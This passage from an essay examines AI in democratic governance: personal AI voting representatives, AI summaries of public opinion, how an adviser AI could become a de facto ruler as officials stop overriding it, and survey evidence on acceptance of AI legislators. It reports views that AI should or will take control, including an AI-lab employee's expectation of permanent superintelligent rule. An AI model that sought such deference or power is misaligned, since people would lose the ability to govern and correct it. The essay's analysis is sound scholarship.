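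Alexander's third proposal, a personal AI for citizens, responds to problems with both representative and direct democracy. Elected representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, and citizens who vote on laws directly may lack the time or knowledge to do it well. On Astral Codex Ten, he complains that California interest groups put misleading measures on the ballot. In his example, an "End Homelessness Act" spends one cent on homelessness and, in a passage near the end, gives $10 billion to its sponsors. A personal AI could read every clause. Citizens could train it by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a political commentator they like and listing their disagreements.

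This design does best on equal standing, because everyone has one equal vote. Citizens also supply their own values, so no single AI decides how much the poorest matter. As in enlightened preference voting, someone still has to estimate what people would want if they knew more, but each person can see and correct the estimate of their own view.

That power of correction conflicts with negotiation, though. Suppose Ana opposes higher bus fares but cares more about keeping her local clinic open. Her AI votes for the higher fares in return for other people's support for the clinic. If Ana then overrides the vote on fares and keeps the clinic, other representatives will have no reason to trust hers again. If her override cancels the whole bargain, agreements among millions of people could collapse whenever some of them changed their minds. Citizens could vote on complete bargains instead, but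 they would have to understand long, complicated packages, which the AIs were supposed to spare them from doing.

Letting citizens override their own representatives also does little to stop a bad law. Suppose 54% of the representatives support a law and 2% of citizens check how theirs voted. Even if all of those citizens switched their votes from yes to no, the law would still pass with 52%. A fault shared by all the representatives could therefore lead to a bad law even if everyone who checked noticed the fault.

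The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed a similar scheme. Lechterman (2025), in *Could AI replace politicians?*, objects that the experts who designed its algorithms would hold the real power. Voting is probably the only legitimate way to authorize them, so the scheme might only replace one kind of representative with another. Elected designers with a narrow job could still be an improvement on today's politicians, so this objection does not defeat the proposal. But voters who lack the time to understand legislation would have to judge negotiation algorithms, which may be harder.

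AI could also help people choose a human representative. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces research on using AI to help voters delegate their votes based on similarity. If the delegates were people, the AI would match voters with delegates, and a person would cast the vote and could be asked to defend it. This would keep more human responsibility than Alexander's design, but lose the AI's ability to study every bill in detail.

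### Summaries that inform without binding

AI can also report what a society's members think without voting on their behalf. Revel and Pénigaud describe how such tools developed. Opinion polls ask a small sample a fixed set of questions. Platforms such as Polis let participants write their own statements and rate one another's, and an algorithm uses the ratings to find statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Language models go further because they can read and summarize long answers that people write in their own words.

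The method used to combine people's ratings affects the result. Suppose 60 drivers and 40 cyclists rate two statements about a street. If 58 drivers and 4 cyclists support the first, it has 62 supporters. If 33 drivers and 24 cyclists support the second, it has 57. The first wins a simple count, but an algorithm looking for common ground would rank the second higher because a majority of each group supports it. A report could present either statement as "what residents want".

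Such summaries can help people discover unexpected agreement, but Revel and Pénigaud think they should not bind anyone, partly because a single collective will may not exist. They also think a people can be free only if no account of what it wants is treated as its actual will. Otherwise, opponents of a summary would seem to be resisting themselves, and rulers could use the summary to silence them.

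Another reason is that people can see how voting treats them as equals. Each person knows that everyone has one vote and that everyone else knows it too. People don't get this assurance when a language model turns a million essays into one page, so those who agreed to be bound by the result would not know what they were agreeing to. The model's choices also can't be properly justified. It can produce plausible reasons for almost any summary, and Revel and Pénigaud argue that it has no stable commitments that people could use to judge those reasons.

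The argument from visibility needs qualification, because many voters could not explain how their own country turns votes into seats. But anyone who learns the rule can recount the ballots and get the same answer, while a language model might write a different summary each time it runs. The argument is also compatible with a compromise in which the AI drafts a proposal from people's comments and citizens then vote on whether to make it binding.

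The tools are also far from summarizing the views of a nation. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind mediation tool that drafts statements a group might accept, worked with about five people at a time in the trials Revel and Pénigaud reviewed. Another method covered 100 people but split them into groups of at most 20. Revel and Pénigaud also warn that even if summaries only inform, leaders might use them to justify decisions they had already made.

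### How an adviser could become a ruler

Leaving the final decision to people achieves little if they always do what the AI recommends. In Slater's story, politicians were adopting all of Landru's proposals before any referendum gave it power. Officials could come to do the same by learning from experience.

Suppose that on questions with a correct yes-or-no answer, an AI is right 95% of the time and a minister 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 decisions they would disagree 230 times. The AI would be right in 190 of those cases and the minister in 40. If she overrode the AI every time they disagreed, she would be wrong about five times out of six. Journalists would notice, and she would probably soon stop overriding it.

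Blame could make her stop even sooner. A minister who follows bad advice can point to the AI's record, but she has no such excuse if she rejects good advice. If she expects four times as much blame for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it, she will override it only when she is more than 80% sure that it is wrong. If the two mistakes are equally harmful to the public, she should override it whenever she is more than 50% sure.

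Defenders of AI advisers can reply that the minister need not override the AI in all 230 cases. Suppose that in 30 of them she knows something the AI does not, for example that a hospital has reported false figures, and that she is right in 25 of those 30. If she always followed the AI, all 50 of its mistakes would become policy. If she overrides it only in those 30 cases, she corrects 25 mistakes and adds 5, leaving 30. The two together do better than the AI alone, although she is the worse judge overall. This works only if she can recognize the right cases, which an overconfident minister would not. A public record of which kinds of override had worked would help her recognize them.

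Some overrides also reflect the minister's values, such as the weight she gives to the poorest fifth, and anyone who counts these as errors is assuming that the AI has the right priorities.

An adviser whose advice is usually followed is still not the ruler. A prime minister who nearly always follows the chief medical officer's advice still governs, provided that she could refuse it. But she could lose the ability to refuse if she never practises making decisions. To prevent this, officials could decide a random sample of cases themselves before seeing the AI's advice, then compare their decisions with the advice before acting.

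The reply is most convincing when the AI is only somewhat better than the people it advises. If it were right 99.9% of the time and nobody could follow its reasoning, a minister would rarely know better, and she would struggle to tell when she did. Her power to override it might then mainly protect against sabotage or an obvious breakdown.

### What people say they would accept

In 2021 IE University, in Spain, asked people whether they favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Respondents could be strongly or somewhat in favour or against. NBC Washington gives the sample as 2,769 people in 11 countries. *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reports that 51% of Europeans were in favour, including 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia. Support was 75% in China and 40% in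 the United States. More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported the idea, but most of those over 55 did not. In the UK, 31% of respondents were in favour, according to the university's press release.

The headline of IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, is misleading. The survey question was about giving an AI only some of the seats, and it did not mention robots. It also combined this proposal with reducing the number of politicians, so someone who wanted only the reduction had a reason to say yes. The question described an AI that would maximize the respondent's interests, which assumes that the AI would be aligned with them, one of the main points in dispute.

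The differences between countries are large, but the European majority of 51% is doubtful. If each country supplied about 250 people chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for one country and 2 for the nine European countries together. The European result would then be consistent with a small majority against.

Other answers suggest that the wording mattered. IE University's *One in four europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports a 2019 survey in eight countries, in which only a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions on running the country. Opinion may have changed in two years, and the two surveys did not cover all the same countries, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But in the 2021 survey, only about a third of Europeans preferred an AI to a civil servant for deciding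 their welfare payments. Respondents also ranked ending corruption as the most important step towards improving their belief in democracy, so some of those who wanted AI in parliament may mainly have been expressing a low opinion of its current members.

An experiment gives better evidence about how much power people would let an AI have. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 572 people to read one of three descriptions of how the European Union sets its annual budget. In the first, politicians decided alone (182 people); in the second, an AI decided alone (204); and in the third, an AI proposed the budget and politicians passed it (186). Participants then rated the process and its results on five-point scales. The table shows how far the average ratings differed from those for politicians alone.

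| What people rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness and suitability of the process | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Likelihood of achieving the budget's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Agreement with the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

The last three differences in the right-hand column could easily be due to chance. The others are statistically significant. People therefore rated the combined process about as highly as politicians alone, except that they thought it gave citizens less say. Even politicians alone scored only 1.90 out of 5 on that question.

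All three groups saw the same pie chart of the budget, but people agreed with the budget less when they read that an AI had decided alone. Starke and Lünich had expected the AI to score higher than politicians on achieving goals, but it scored lower. Participants read that the AI used all available data to deliver optimal results, but weren't told what "optimal" meant, so they may reasonably have wondered whose priorities it followed.

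The participants were unpaid volunteers from a German online panel, and 59% had been through higher education, so they did not represent Europeans in general. The experiment took place in April 2019. Like IE University's surveys, it predates ChatGPT, through which most people first talked to a capable AI, so answers might be different now.

More recent evidence concerns people close to the AI industry. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even optimistic visions of a future run by AI leave little room for human self-determination. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories believes, in some form, that AI should or will take control. She formed this impression during her first weeks in San Francisco, so it is much weaker evidence than a survey.

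### Acceptance and legitimacy

Studies like these help predict whether an arrangement would work. Taxpayers may try harder to avoid taxes if they think an AI's budget is unfair. Starke and Lünich's results suggest that leaving the decision to politicians would reduce this problem.

These survey results do not show that the arrangement would be legitimate. People who answer a survey are not authorizing anything, and those who approved of AI legislators did not know who would build the systems or how anyone could remove them. Even if 51% of a country would accept an AI legislator, the other 49% could still ask what gives it the right to govern them.

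Low acceptance does not prove that an arrangement is illegitimate either, since people may reject a fair procedure because it is unfamiliar.

People may accept AI rule only because they think they have no choice. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. If a survey measured only whether he would accept such a ruler, it might count him as a supporter.
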